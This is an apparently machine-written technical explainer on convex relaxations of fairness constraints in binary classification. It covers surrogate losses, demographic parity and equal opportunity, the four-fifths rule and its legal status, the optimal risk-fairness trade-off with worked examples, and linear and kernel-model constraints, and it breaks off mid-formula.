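# Convex relaxations of fairness constraints in classification: guarantees and the trade-off between risk and fairness

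## What a fairness constraint asks of a classifier, and why it is hard to optimise

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes. When the cases are people, one class is usually the favourable decision, such as an interview, a loan or release before trial. A fairness constraint limits how far the rate of favourable decisions may differ between groups, for example between men and women. Developers can try to meet this limit by altering the training data, adjusting the decisions afterwards, or building the constraint into training. The last approach is mathematically difficult because the rate comes from counting yes-or-no decisions, while the algorithms that fit most classifiers require a quantity that varies gradually. A common remedy is convex relaxation, which replaces the count with a function of the classifier's output that is easier to optimise. The fairness and accuracy of the resulting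 classifier then depend on how closely this function tracks the count.

### Scores, decisions and losses

Each classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) from a person's features x. The decision is favourable if f(x) > 0 and unfavourable otherwise. Each training example also has a true label y, which is +1 or −1. In lending, for example, y is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if they defaulted.

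The 0–1 loss equals 1 when the decision disagrees with the label and 0 when it agrees. Its expected value over the whole population is the classifier's risk, and its average over the training examples is the empirical risk, which is the only one of the two we can compute. Because some mistakes are more serious than others, *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a missed positive the weight 1 − α and a false positive the weight α, so the two count equally when α = 1/2.

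Ordinary training rarely minimises the 0–1 loss itself. A small change to the model usually flips no decisions, so the empirical risk stays flat and an algorithm gets no hint about which way to move. The standard fix is a surrogate, a function of the score that stands in for the step from 0 to 1. Write m = y·f(x) for the margin, which is positive when the decision is right. Two surrogates dominate:

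- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m));
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

For a mild mistake, m = −1, the logistic loss is 1.31 and the hinge loss is 2. For a bad mistake, m = −3, they are 3.05 and 4. For a correct decision with m = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.

Both are convex. A function g is convex if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never dips below the graph:

g(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θg(u) + (1 − θ)g(v), for all u and v and every θ between 0 and 1.

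With the inequality reversed, g is concave. Convexity is useful because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. A function is smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient changes at a bounded rate, so that |g′(u) − g′(v)| ≤ L|u − v| for some fixed number L. L determines how long a downhill step an algorithm can safely take. The logistic loss is convex and smooth, with L = 1/4. The hinge loss is convex but has a corner at m = 1, so it is not smooth. The S-shaped sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is smooth but not convex.

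Convexity in the score carries over to the model's parameters when the score is linear in those parameters, as in logistic regression. It generally does not carry over in a neural network, whatever the loss.

In the ideal case, where we minimise over all possible functions, replacing the 0–1 loss at α = 1/2 with the logistic or hinge loss does not change the resulting decisions. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency. Song and colleagues start from the observation that much less is known about whether it holds when the objective includes a fairness term.

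### Eight applicants and three measures

A toy example will serve throughout. Eight people apply for a job, four from group A and four from group B, and a classifier gives them these scores:

| Group | Scores | Favourable decisions | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |

The fairness gap, B's rate minus A's, is 0.5. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 1/3.

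These figures measure the violation of demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions in both groups, whatever their true labels. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people whose true label is positive. Equalized odds also requires equal rates among people whose true label is negative. Each criterion can be measured as the difference between the two groups' rates, which should be near 0, or as their ratio, which should be near 1.

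| Measure | Rate to compare between groups | As a difference | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(f > 0) in each group | B's rate minus A's | lower rate over higher |
| Equal opportunity | P(f > 0) among those with y = +1 | the same, among true positives | the same, among true positives |
| Equalized odds | P(f > 0) among y = +1, and again among y = −1 | the larger of the two gaps | the smaller of the two ratios |

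In practice, users allow some deviation from exact equality. They either set a tolerance τ and require the gap to lie between −τ and τ, or set a minimum for the ratio.

The choice between measures depends partly on how far one trusts the labels. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, discuss COMPAS, a pretrial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool labelled 44.9% of black defendants high-risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants. These gaps of about 21 and 20 percentage points clearly violate equalized odds. Oneto and Chiappa nonetheless think equalized odds was the wrong measure. A model that perfectly reproduces its labels automatically satisfies equalized odds, so if the labels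 reflect where the police patrol most heavily, the model inherits that pattern without violating the constraint. Equal opportunity has the same weakness. Demographic parity avoids it by ignoring the labels, but even a flawless classifier violates demographic parity when the groups really do differ in their share of positive labels.

The COMPAS figures also show that a ratio depends on which outcome the rates count. The gap between the groups is 19.7 points both for reoffenders the tool missed and for those it caught, since one rate is 100% minus the other. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.59 for the misses (28.0 over 47.7) and 0.73 for the catches (52.3 over 72.0). Anyone who states a fairness requirement as a ratio therefore has to specify the outcome. A minimum ratio also allows a smaller gap as decisions get rarer. A minimum of 0.8 allows a gap of 18 points when the higher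 rate is 90%, but only 2 points when it is 10%.

All of these measures depend on the threshold. If the threshold for the eight applicants rises from 0 to 2, only the applicant in group A with a score of 3 is accepted. The rates become 1/4 and 0, and the gap changes sign. Oneto and Chiappa describe a stricter criterion, strong demographic parity, which requires the distribution of scores to be the same in both groups and so holds at every threshold. The constraints that follow apply to decisions at a single threshold, zero.

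### The four-fifths rule

US employment law supplies the best-known ratio threshold. Under guidelines that the EEOC (1978), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted jointly with three other agencies, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of adverse impact. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, write the rule as a pair of inequalities, one for each direction:

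0.8 × (rate in A) ≤ (rate in B) and 0.8 × (rate in B) ≤ (rate in A).

This form still makes sense when a rate is zero. The rates for the eight applicants violate the inequality on the right, since 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 and group A's rate is only 1/4. With four people in each group, only equal rates can pass, because the highest ratio between unequal rates is 0.75, for three out of four against four out of four.

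Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The first exception covers this example. If someone picked four of the eight applicants by lot, a split at least as lopsided as one against three would occur in 34 of the 70 possible draws, nearly half.

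The four-fifths rule is a screening device, and using it to train a classifier changes its purpose. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, make this point about statistical tests of disparity in general. Courts apply such tests in retrospect to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers who adopt one as a fairness metric use it in advance as an objective that shapes the model.

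The rule's legal standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects without regard to intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which, as it stands in the U.S. Code, still makes an employment practice unlawful if it causes a disparate impact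 and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That provision does not mention the number 0.8, so a developer would do best to treat the four-fifths rule as one possible setting of the threshold that has been used in the past.

### Whether the classifier may see the group

An attribute-aware classifier can use group membership to make predictions, while an attribute-blind classifier cannot, although its developers may still use membership during training to measure and reduce the gap between groups. Blindness makes the problem harder because the model cannot raise one group's scores directly. It can only change how it weighs the other features, which also changes the scores of people in the other group who share them.

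Blindness is sometimes unavoidable, either because the employer or lender does not know the group at the moment of decision or because the law requires it. The same title of the U.S. Code forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An attribute-aware hiring model with a demographic parity constraint comes very close to doing this, since its optimal rule amounts to a separate cutoff for each group.

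Leaving the protected attribute out does not by itself make a classifier fair. As Khatti and colleagues note, the remaining features can be correlated with it and reproduce the disparity. Attribute-blind training therefore still needs a constraint, but that constraint may be legally risky. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the view that even a facially neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reasoning, a constraint on racial selection rates would be suspect even in a model that does not use race at decision time. A court may disagree with this executive-branch reading, but a developer of hiring software in the United States cannot assume that excluding race from the model's inputs makes the constraint lawful.

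### Why the exact constraint resists optimisation

If we gradually raise the score of one rejected applicant in group A from −1 and leave the other seven applicants' scores unchanged, the fairness gap is 0.5 at a score of −0.5 and still 0.5 at −0.01. Just above zero, group A's rate jumps from 1/4 to 2/4 and the gap drops to 0.25, where it stays however high the score rises.

The gap is therefore a step function of that one score. It is discontinuous at zero, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. A gradient-based algorithm that starts at −1 finds a slope of 0, which gives no indication that raising the score would help. By contrast, the logistic loss for the same person, assuming a positive true label, has a slope of −0.73 at −1, so a gradient descent step would raise the score.

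The constraint is non-convex as well. A convex problem needs a feasible set that contains every mixture of its members, so if two classifiers satisfy the constraint, their average must satisfy it too. That fails here. Suppose two other models score the same eight people:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −3, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | −1, 3, −1, −1 | −3, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
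| Average of the two | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |

Each model accepts one person from each group, so it has perfect parity. Their average accepts two people from A and nobody from B. An algorithm that moves in a straight line from one fair classifier towards another can therefore pass through very unfair ones.

The 0–1 loss has the same defects, since it also counts signs, and replacing it with a convex surrogate removes them. The same replacement only partly works for the fairness constraint, because of the direction of the inequalities.

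Training only ever tries to make the loss small. A surrogate that lies above the 0–1 loss is therefore good enough: if the average hinge loss is 0.1, the error rate on the training data is at most 0.1. The fairness constraint, by contrast, limits the gap from above and from below. Take the upper limit, gap ≤ τ. B's acceptance rate minus A's acceptance rate is the same thing as B's acceptance rate plus A's rejection rate, minus 1. Acceptances in B and rejections in A are now both counts to keep small, just like errors. Choose a convex function u that lies above the step, so that u(t) is at least 1 for positive t and never negative, and define

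G = (average of u(f) over B) + (average of u(−f) over A) − 1.

When f is linear in its parameters, G is convex. G is also never smaller than the true gap, so the convex constraint G ≤ τ guarantees that the true gap is at most τ on the training data.

With the same surrogate, the lower limit, gap ≥ −τ, becomes −G ≤ τ. Because −G is concave, the classifiers that satisfy this constraint lie outside a convex region, and they generally don't form a convex set themselves. The, constraint also no longer guarantees the lower limit, because G overstates the gap and can be above −τ while the gap is below it. Only affine functions are both convex and concave, so a single surrogate that keeps both limits convex must be affine in the scores, which makes it a crude approximation of a step function.

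One could instead give the lower limit a convex surrogate of its own by swapping the groups:

H = (average of u(f) over A) + (average of u(−f) over B) − 1.

Convexity implies u(t) + u(−t) ≥ 2u(0), and u(0) is at least 1 because u is continuous and lies above the step. Adding up the averages gives G + H ≥ 2 for every classifier. No classifier can therefore satisfy both G ≤ τ and H ≤ τ unless τ is at least 1, and a tolerance of 1 permits any gap. Someone who is sure which group the classifier will favour can impose one limit and drop the other, but the classifier may then favour the other group too much. Anyone who is not sure must give up either the guarantee or the convexity.

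Moving fairness from the constraints into the objective does not remove this difficulty. Song and colleagues write the penalised objective as a surrogate for accuracy minus λ times a surrogate for fairness, where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. Subtracting the convex fairness surrogate adds a concave term, which can make the objective non-convex. If both surrogates are plain logistic losses and the target is demographic parity, the curvature of the objective in each person's score is (1 − λ) times that of the logistic loss. The problem therefore stays convex when λ < 1, but when λ > 1 the objective is concave in every score and, if scores are unrestricted, has no minimum.

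## The exact trade-off between risk and fairness

The trade-off curve plots, for each tolerance τ, the lowest risk of any classifier whose fairness gap lies between −τ and τ. Every classifier lies on or above this curve, and its height above the curve is its excess risk, the accuracy it loses beyond what its level of fairness requires. As τ shrinks, the curve rises above the lowest unconstrained risk. The fairness constraint itself causes this rise, so no training method can avoid it, and a relaxation can add only excess risk.

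### How the constraint moves the threshold

Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the true label +1. Rejecting this person is a mistake with probability η(x), and accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − η(x). Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected error by 1 − 2η(x). Without a fairness constraint, the best rule accepts everyone with η(x) > 1/2, because this change is negative for them.

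Accepting someone also changes the gap, in proportion to a weight w. Let p_A and p_B be the two groups' shares of the population. Under demographic parity, w = 1/p_B for members of B, whose acceptance raises the gap, and w = −1/p_A for members of A, whose acceptance lowers it.

The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price t on the gap and minimises risk + t × gap. Both terms are sums of the effects of individual acceptances, so we can minimise the total one person at a time. Accepting a person is worthwhile if 1 − 2η(x) + t·w < 0, or equivalently if

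η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·w.

When the unconstrained rule favours B, t is positive, which raises B's threshold and lowers A's. Raising t further can only shrink B's lead and increase the risk, so the best classifier for a given tolerance τ uses the smallest t that brings the gap down to τ.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives rules of this form for constraints that allow some deviation from equality. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to give the thresholds explicitly. This classical result in statistics solves the same kind of mathematical problem, finding the test that detects the most real effects while keeping false alarms below a set level.

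### A worked example

Suppose two groups are equally large. In group B, η is uniform between 0.2 and 1, and in group A it is uniform between 0 and 0.8. A common threshold of 0.5 accepts (1 − 0.5)/0.8 = 62.5% of B and (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 37.5% of A, so the gap is 0.25. The risk is 28.75%, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

Since p_A = p_B = 1/2, the optimal thresholds are 0.5 + s for B and 0.5 − s for A, with s = t. B's acceptance rate becomes (0.5 − s)/0.8 and A's becomes (0.3 + s)/0.8, which gives a gap of

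g = 0.25 − 2.5s.

To find the cost, take a member of B with η = 0.5 + u, where u is between 0 and s. The new threshold rejects this person, which raises the expected error by 2u. The density of η is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the total for group B is the integral of 2u × 1.25 from 0 to s, or 1.25s². Group A contributes the same amount by symmetry, and the average over both groups is therefore also 1.25s². Substituting s = (0.25 − g)/2.5 gives

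cost of fairness = 1.25s² = 0.2(0.25 − g)².

| Gap | Threshold for B | Threshold for A | Risk | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2875 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2906 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.2955 | 0.0080 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.3000 | 0.0125 |

Full parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and halving the gap lowers it by only a quarter of that. The early reductions lose little accuracy because they change decisions about people with η close to 0.5, for whom accepting and rejecting are almost equally likely to be correct. Closing the last percentage point of the gap loses 49 times as much accuracy as closing the first. The slope of the curve is t, so t = 0.1 at parity means that closing the last point of the gap lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

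A classifier can reach parity with more risk than necessary. If we leave A's threshold at 0.5 and raise B's to 0.7, both acceptance rates are 37.5%, but the risk rises by 0.025. Parity requires only half of that increase. The other half is excess risk, which we would miss if we measured only the gap in acceptance rates.

The four-fifths rule requires 0.8 × (rate in B) − (rate in A) ≤ 0. An acceptance in B therefore counts only 0.8 times as much as one in A, and the optimal thresholds shift by unequal amounts, to 0.5 + 0.8t in B and 0.5 − t in A. Menon and Williamson's treatment of ratios gives the same shifts. In the example, thresholds of about 0.549 and 0.439 meet the rule and raise the risk by 0.38 percentage points, less than a third of the increase under parity.

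### Equal opportunity and hidden membership

For equal opportunity, only accepting people with positive labels affects the gap. Accepting a member of B whose label is positive with probability η therefore raises the gap in proportion to η/q_B, where q_B is the share of the whole population that belongs to B and has a positive label, and q_A is the corresponding share for A.

If the classifier cannot see membership, it has to work with probabilities. Let b(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to B, and b₊(x) the same probability given that their true label is positive. The same person-by-person minimisation gives all four rules:

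| Target | Threshold if membership is visible | Threshold if membership is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | B: 1/2 + t/(2p_B); A: 1/2 − t/(2p_A) | 1/2 + t·(b(x) − p_B)/(2p_A p_B) |
| Equal opportunity | B: q_B/(2q_B − t); A: q_A/(2q_A + t) | 1/(2 − t·v(x)), where v(x) = b₊(x)/q_B − (1 − b₊(x))/q_A |

These hold as long as the denominators are positive. In the visible column, η is the probability of a positive label given both the features and the group. If false positives have weight α and missed positives have weight 1 − α, the thresholds start from α instead of 1/2.

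The 2024 preprint by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban omits the factor 2 from the denominator of the demographic parity threshold in one place, although the derivation requires it. The scale of the multiplier also varies between papers, so the example reaches parity at t = 0.1 here but at λ = 0.2 in the version that Song and colleagues use.

In the uniform example, a common threshold of 0.5 accepts 78.1% of the actual positives in B and 60.9% of those in A. Thresholds of 0.562 for B and 0.429 for A bring both rates to 71.3% and increase the risk by 0.56 percentage points. In this population, equal opportunity increases the risk less than half as much as demographic parity does, but it leaves a gap of 0.08 between the groups' overall acceptance rates.

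The approach extends to more groups and classes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) treats every combination of attributes, such as race and gender, as a group and compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Each group then has one multiplier, and a person's threshold shifts by a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each group with each label. Equalized odds needs two multipliers even with two groups, because it constrains two gaps.

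Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study fairness measures in which the benefit of a decision depends on the person's true outcome. For example, a medical treatment may help people who have the disease and harm those who do not. The optimal rule still consists of thresholds for each group, but it can accept people below a threshold rather than above it, which favors those less likely to have the positive outcome.

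### The price of not seeing the group

In the blind rule for demographic parity, the threshold rises for people who are more likely than average to belong to B and falls for everyone else. The shift is small where the features reveal little about group membership. Hou and Zhang (2024) point out in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* that, for equal opportunity, the sign of the corresponding weight is the best guess of a person's group, and its size reflects the confidence in that guess. If confidence is low for most people, closing the gap requires a much larger t.

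The uniform example shows how much this can increase risk. Suppose the classifier sees only η. Anyone with η below 0.2 belongs to A and anyone above 0.8 belongs to B, but between 0.2 and 0.8 the two groups are equally common. Moving the threshold within that range changes both acceptance rates equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The classifier can only reduce the gap by rejecting people above 0.8 or accepting people below 0.2.

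To reach parity with the least added risk, the classifier rejects everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 and accepts everyone between 0.1 and 0.2. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%, as they did with visible membership, but risk rises by 0.0875 instead of 0.0125, seven times as much. Halving the gap adds 0.0406, nearly half the increase needed for parity, compared with a quarter when membership was visible. Even the first reductions in the gap add substantial risk because every reversed decision concerns someone whose label was fairly predictable.

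The resulting rule is also hard to defend to the people it affects. It rejects an applicant with an 85% chance of success and accepts one with a 15% chance because those values reveal their groups. These decisions therefore depend on inferred membership, even though membership is never an input. Real features usually reveal more about membership in the middle range than in this example, so the penalty is often smaller. But a blind classifier can also start from a higher risk, since membership may help to predict the label.

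Hou and Zhang study the same trade-off when a developer has only a finite sample and wants a guarantee that the gap stays below the tolerance. They find that if the constraint is too strict, the excess risk of a blind classifier may approach a constant, at which point its predictions are no longer useful.

### Why the curve is convex

In the earlier hiring example, averaging the scores of two models with no gap produced a model with a large gap. If a coin toss instead decides which of the two models handles each applicant, each group's expected acceptance rate is the average of the two models' rates for that group, so the expected gap is zero.

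Choosing at random between any two classifiers, the first with probability θ and the second with probability 1 − θ, gives a risk and a gap that are the corresponding weighted averages. If two points on a graph of risk against gap are attainable, so is every point on the straight line between them. The lowest attainable risk therefore never lies above such a line, which makes the trade-off curve convex. As the gap shrinks, each further reduction of the same size raises the lowest attainable risk by at least as much as the one before.

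Randomisation matters most when many people share the same η. Suppose that everyone in B has η = 0.7, everyone in A has η = 0.4, and the groups are equally large. The unconstrained rule accepts all of B and none of A, for a gap of 1. If people in the same group with the same features must get the same decision, the only way to reduce the gap is to accept everyone or reject everyone. Accepting everyone increases the risk less, but still adds 0.1, even if the tolerance is 0.5. If the classifier may instead accept each member of A with probability 1/2, it reaches a gap of 0.5 and adds only 0.05 to the risk. The drawback is that people with identical records get different decisions.

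When η varies continuously, as in the uniform example, almost nobody has a value of η exactly at a threshold, so the optimal rule doesn't need to randomise. Zeng and colleagues assume this continuity in their main results and require carefully chosen randomisation when it doesn't hold. Menon and Williamson caution that their convexity result covers differences between rates but not ratios.

The problem is convex in the acceptance probabilities, which we can choose separately for every x. Hou and Zhang note that it is generally non-convex in a model's parameters, so gradient-based training still faces the obstacles that motivate a relaxation. If the probabilities of labels and group membership are known, however, finding the multipliers is a convex problem. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of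 classes when group membership is unavailable at decision time. Its rule adjusts the probability of each class, picks the class with the largest adjusted probability and randomises between tied classes. Post-processing is based on applying such thresholds to a trained model.

### When fairness costs nothing

If the unconstrained optimum already has a gap within the tolerance, then t = 0 and the fairness constraint does not increase the risk. In the uniform example, this holds for every tolerance of 0.25 or more. Menon and Williamson show that the size of this range depends on how closely the label and group membership are related. The range is larger when the people with a high η are not the ones likely to belong to B, and when the features are weak predictors of membership.

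In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, people are spread evenly over a line from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has a positive label, and everyone above some point c belongs to group B, with the rest in group A. If c = 0, the label and the group coincide, and a perfectly accurate classifier has a demographic parity gap of 1. If c = 0.5, that classifier accepts all of B and a third of A, so the gap falls to 2/3. Allowing a gap of 2/3 or more then adds no risk. As the allowed gap shrinks below 2/3, the risk rises linearly, because every label is certain and each reversed decision adds one full error. When Menon and Williamson instead let η, the probability of a positive label, rise gradually along the line, the risk rises along a curve.

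In the version with certain labels, requiring equal opportunity does not increase risk at any tolerance, because a perfect classifier already satisfies it. Any increase in risk from the constraint therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the labels.

A fairness constraint may also appear to work without increasing risk because the original model was poor. A model well above the curve can become both fairer and more accurate. Wilms and Heitz connect the curve to the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives, in which a court asks whether a decision maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. If a model lies on the curve, no such alternative exists for that measure of fairness and that goal. If it lies above the curve, a better rule exists in principle, but someone still has to find it from the available data.

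### Estimating the curve from data

The formulas require probabilities that nobody knows exactly, but once those probabilities are available, the formulas don't require the features themselves. Wilms and Heitz show that when group membership is visible, the population affects the curve's position only through the distribution of η within each group. This is why the uniform example works without specifying x. Wilms and Heitz trace the curve by evaluating thresholds on a grid.

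Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, turn this into an estimator with error bounds. A soft label is a probability such as 0.7 in place of a yes or no. Given a soft label and a group for each person, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a value of t. For demographic parity, it never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population.
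2. Use one part of the data to estimate the group shares, and insert them into the threshold formulas.
3. Use the rest of the data to estimate the gap and the risk at those thresholds. An accepted person with soft label c contributes 1 − c to the risk, and a rejected person contributes c.
4. Adjust t by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the desired gap.

The estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Estimating the risk to within ε with probability 1 − δ requires 18·ln(6/δ)/ε² soft labels in the second part of the data, or about 860,000 for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% probability. The number required in the first part grows with t² and with the square of the highest density of η, so strict fairness requires more data. These are worst-case figures, and typical errors should be smaller. Still, an error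 of one point would be almost as large as the entire increase in risk from parity in the uniform example.

The guarantee applies to one value of t fixed in advance. Bisection chooses t based on the estimates, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the whole curve. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a fixed grid of t values or proving a bound that holds for all t at once.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income. They compared the estimated curve with the results of four other methods. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve lay below those of three methods and varied the least. The fourth method, MIFPO, often produced an even lower curve for demographic parity. They explain that MIFPO optimises a proxy that can lie below the true curve.

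The Adult result is weaker evidence than the other two because its soft labels came from a logistic regression, while the proofs assume exact probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to people whose true probability is 0.7, the estimated risk for them is 0.1 when the real risk is 0.3. An overconfident model yields a curve that no real classifier can reach, which makes every method compared with it look worse than it is. One should check the probabilities against observed outcomes in each group before using the curve for comparison.

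That check is difficult when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this setting and uses a more demanding definition of the frontier, with separate axes for the error in each group and for unfairness. One classifier dominates another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A classifier that lowers the average risk but raises the error in one group therefore does not count as an improvement.

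## Writing the fairness constraint in convex form

The constructions below differ in which function of the score replaces the yes/no decision, and in whether they use the same function for both limits on the gap. They all assume the score is linear in its parameters, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. The features can include fixed transformations of the raw data, such as squares or products.

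A few facts are usually enough to check whether a constraint is convex. If the score is linear, a function that is convex in the score is also convex in w and b, as the first section noted. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. The parameters that keep a convex function below a constant form a convex set, and so do the parameters that satisfy several such constraints at once. The same reasoning applies to a neural network if we train only its last layer.

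Some data need no fairness constraint. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, first compute the largest gap in favour of B that any classifier could produce. This gap comes from accepting exactly those people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to B, and the opposite classifier gives the largest gap in favour of A. If both gaps are within the tolerance, every classifier satisfies the constraint. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a university that knows only whether an applicant's grades are high, which is true of 51% of the men and 48% of the women, so the gap is at most 3 percentage points under any admission rule. With many detailed features, the largest gaps are nearly always too wide to pass this check, because the features almost identify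 each person in the training data.

### The difference in mean scores

The simplest surrogate is the score itself. The relaxed gap is then B's mean score minus A's, and the constraint limits its size:

|m_B − m_A| ≤ c.

Zafar and colleagues proposed this constraint in 2015 as a limit on the covariance between group membership and the score. To see that the two forms agree, let z be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. Then

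cov(z, f) = E[zf] − E[z]E[f] = p_B m_B − p_B(p_B m_B + p_A m_A) = p_A p_B (m_B − m_A).

The factor p_A p_B is 0.25 when the groups are equally large and 0.09 when one group makes up a tenth of the population. A covariance limit of 0.05 therefore lets the mean scores differ by up to 0.2 in the first case and about 0.56 in the second, so the same limit can be stricter on one dataset than on another.

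Because the score is linear, each group's mean score equals the score of its mean feature vector. If d is B's mean feature vector minus A's, the constant b cancels and m_B − m_A = w·d. The constraint becomes −c ≤ w·d ≤ c. The weights that satisfy it form the region between two parallel planes, which is convex.

Suppose there are two features, with means (2, 1) in B and (1, 3) in A. Then d = (1, −2), and the constraint is

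|w₁ − 2w₂| ≤ c.

With b = 0, the weights (3, 1) give mean scores of 7 in B and 6 in A, so they satisfy the constraint only if c is at least 1. The weights (2, 1) give a mean of 5 in both groups, so they satisfy it for every c.

When c = 0, a change of features can replace the constraint, as Oneto and Chiappa show. In the example, w₂ must equal w₁/2, so the score is w₁(x₁ + x₂/2) + b. The combined feature x₁ + x₂/2 has a mean of 2.5 in both groups, and ordinary training software can fit a model to it without a fairness constraint. In general, we solve w·d = 0 for the weight with the largest entry in d and substitute the result into the score, which leaves one feature fewer. If the training objective penalises large weights, the substitution changes that penalty slightly. Here the original penalty w₁² + w₂² equals 1.25w₁², while the software would apply w₁².

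The limit c is measured in units of the score, so it cannot be read directly as a difference in acceptance rates. Dividing w and b by ten changes no decision but divides the relaxed gap by ten. A relaxed gap of zero also does not imply equal rates. The eight applicants from the first section have a mean score of 0 in both groups but a real gap of 0.5 in acceptance rates.

### How the linear constraint approximates the count

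Zafar and colleagues argued from correlation. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, reach the same constraint from the yes/no decisions. They assume that every score t lies between −M and M. On that range, the step function lies between two parallel lines:

t/M ≤ 1(t > 0) ≤ 1 + t/M,

where 1(t > 0) equals 1 if t is positive and 0 otherwise. If we use the upper line for B's acceptances and the lower line for A's, we get

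gap ≤ (m_B − m_A)/M + 1.

Swapping the lines gives

gap ≥ (m_B − m_A)/M − 1.

These bounds are 2 apart, the width of the whole range of possible gaps. The upper bound guarantees gap ≤ τ only if B's mean score is at least M(1 − τ) below A's, and the lower bound guarantees gap ≥ −τ only if A's mean score is at least that far below B's. No classifier can meet both conditions when τ is below 1. Olfat and Aswani's formula has this problem because it sets the limit on the difference in means to M(τ − 1), which is negative.

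The bounds do support a weaker claim. Any classifier whose real gap is within τ satisfies

|m_B − m_A| ≤ M(1 + τ).

This is a relaxation in the strict sense because it excludes no fair classifier, but it also excludes few unfair ones. With M = 3 and τ = 0.05, it allows mean scores to differ by up to 3.15, when the largest possible difference is 6. In practice, Olfat and Aswani absorb M into the limit and tune the result, as with the limit on the covariance.

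Because b cancels, the constraint is the same at every decision threshold. It matches only the means of the two score distributions, so Olfat and Aswani add a second constraint that brings the variances closer together. The variance of the scores within each group is a convex quadratic function of w, but the difference between two such functions usually isn't convex, so adding this constraint gives up the convexity of the problem.

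### Kernel models

A kernel model can separate people along a curved boundary and still be linear in its parameters. It scores a new person by comparing them with the n people in the training data:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x).

The kernel k measures how similar two people are, and it equals the inner product of their feature vectors after a fixed transformation. The transformation can produce infinitely many features, but the computer only has to evaluate k.

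*Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) attributes the fairness method for these models to Donini and colleagues, and Oneto and Chiappa derive its constraint. For each training example i, let sᵢ be its average similarity to the members of B minus its average similarity to the members of A. Averaging the scores within each group and subtracting gives

m_B − m_A = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ.

The numbers sᵢ depend only on the data, so we can compute them once before training. The constraint |α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ| ≤ c is linear in the parameters and again describes the space between two parallel planes, now in n dimensions.

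The full training problem is to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

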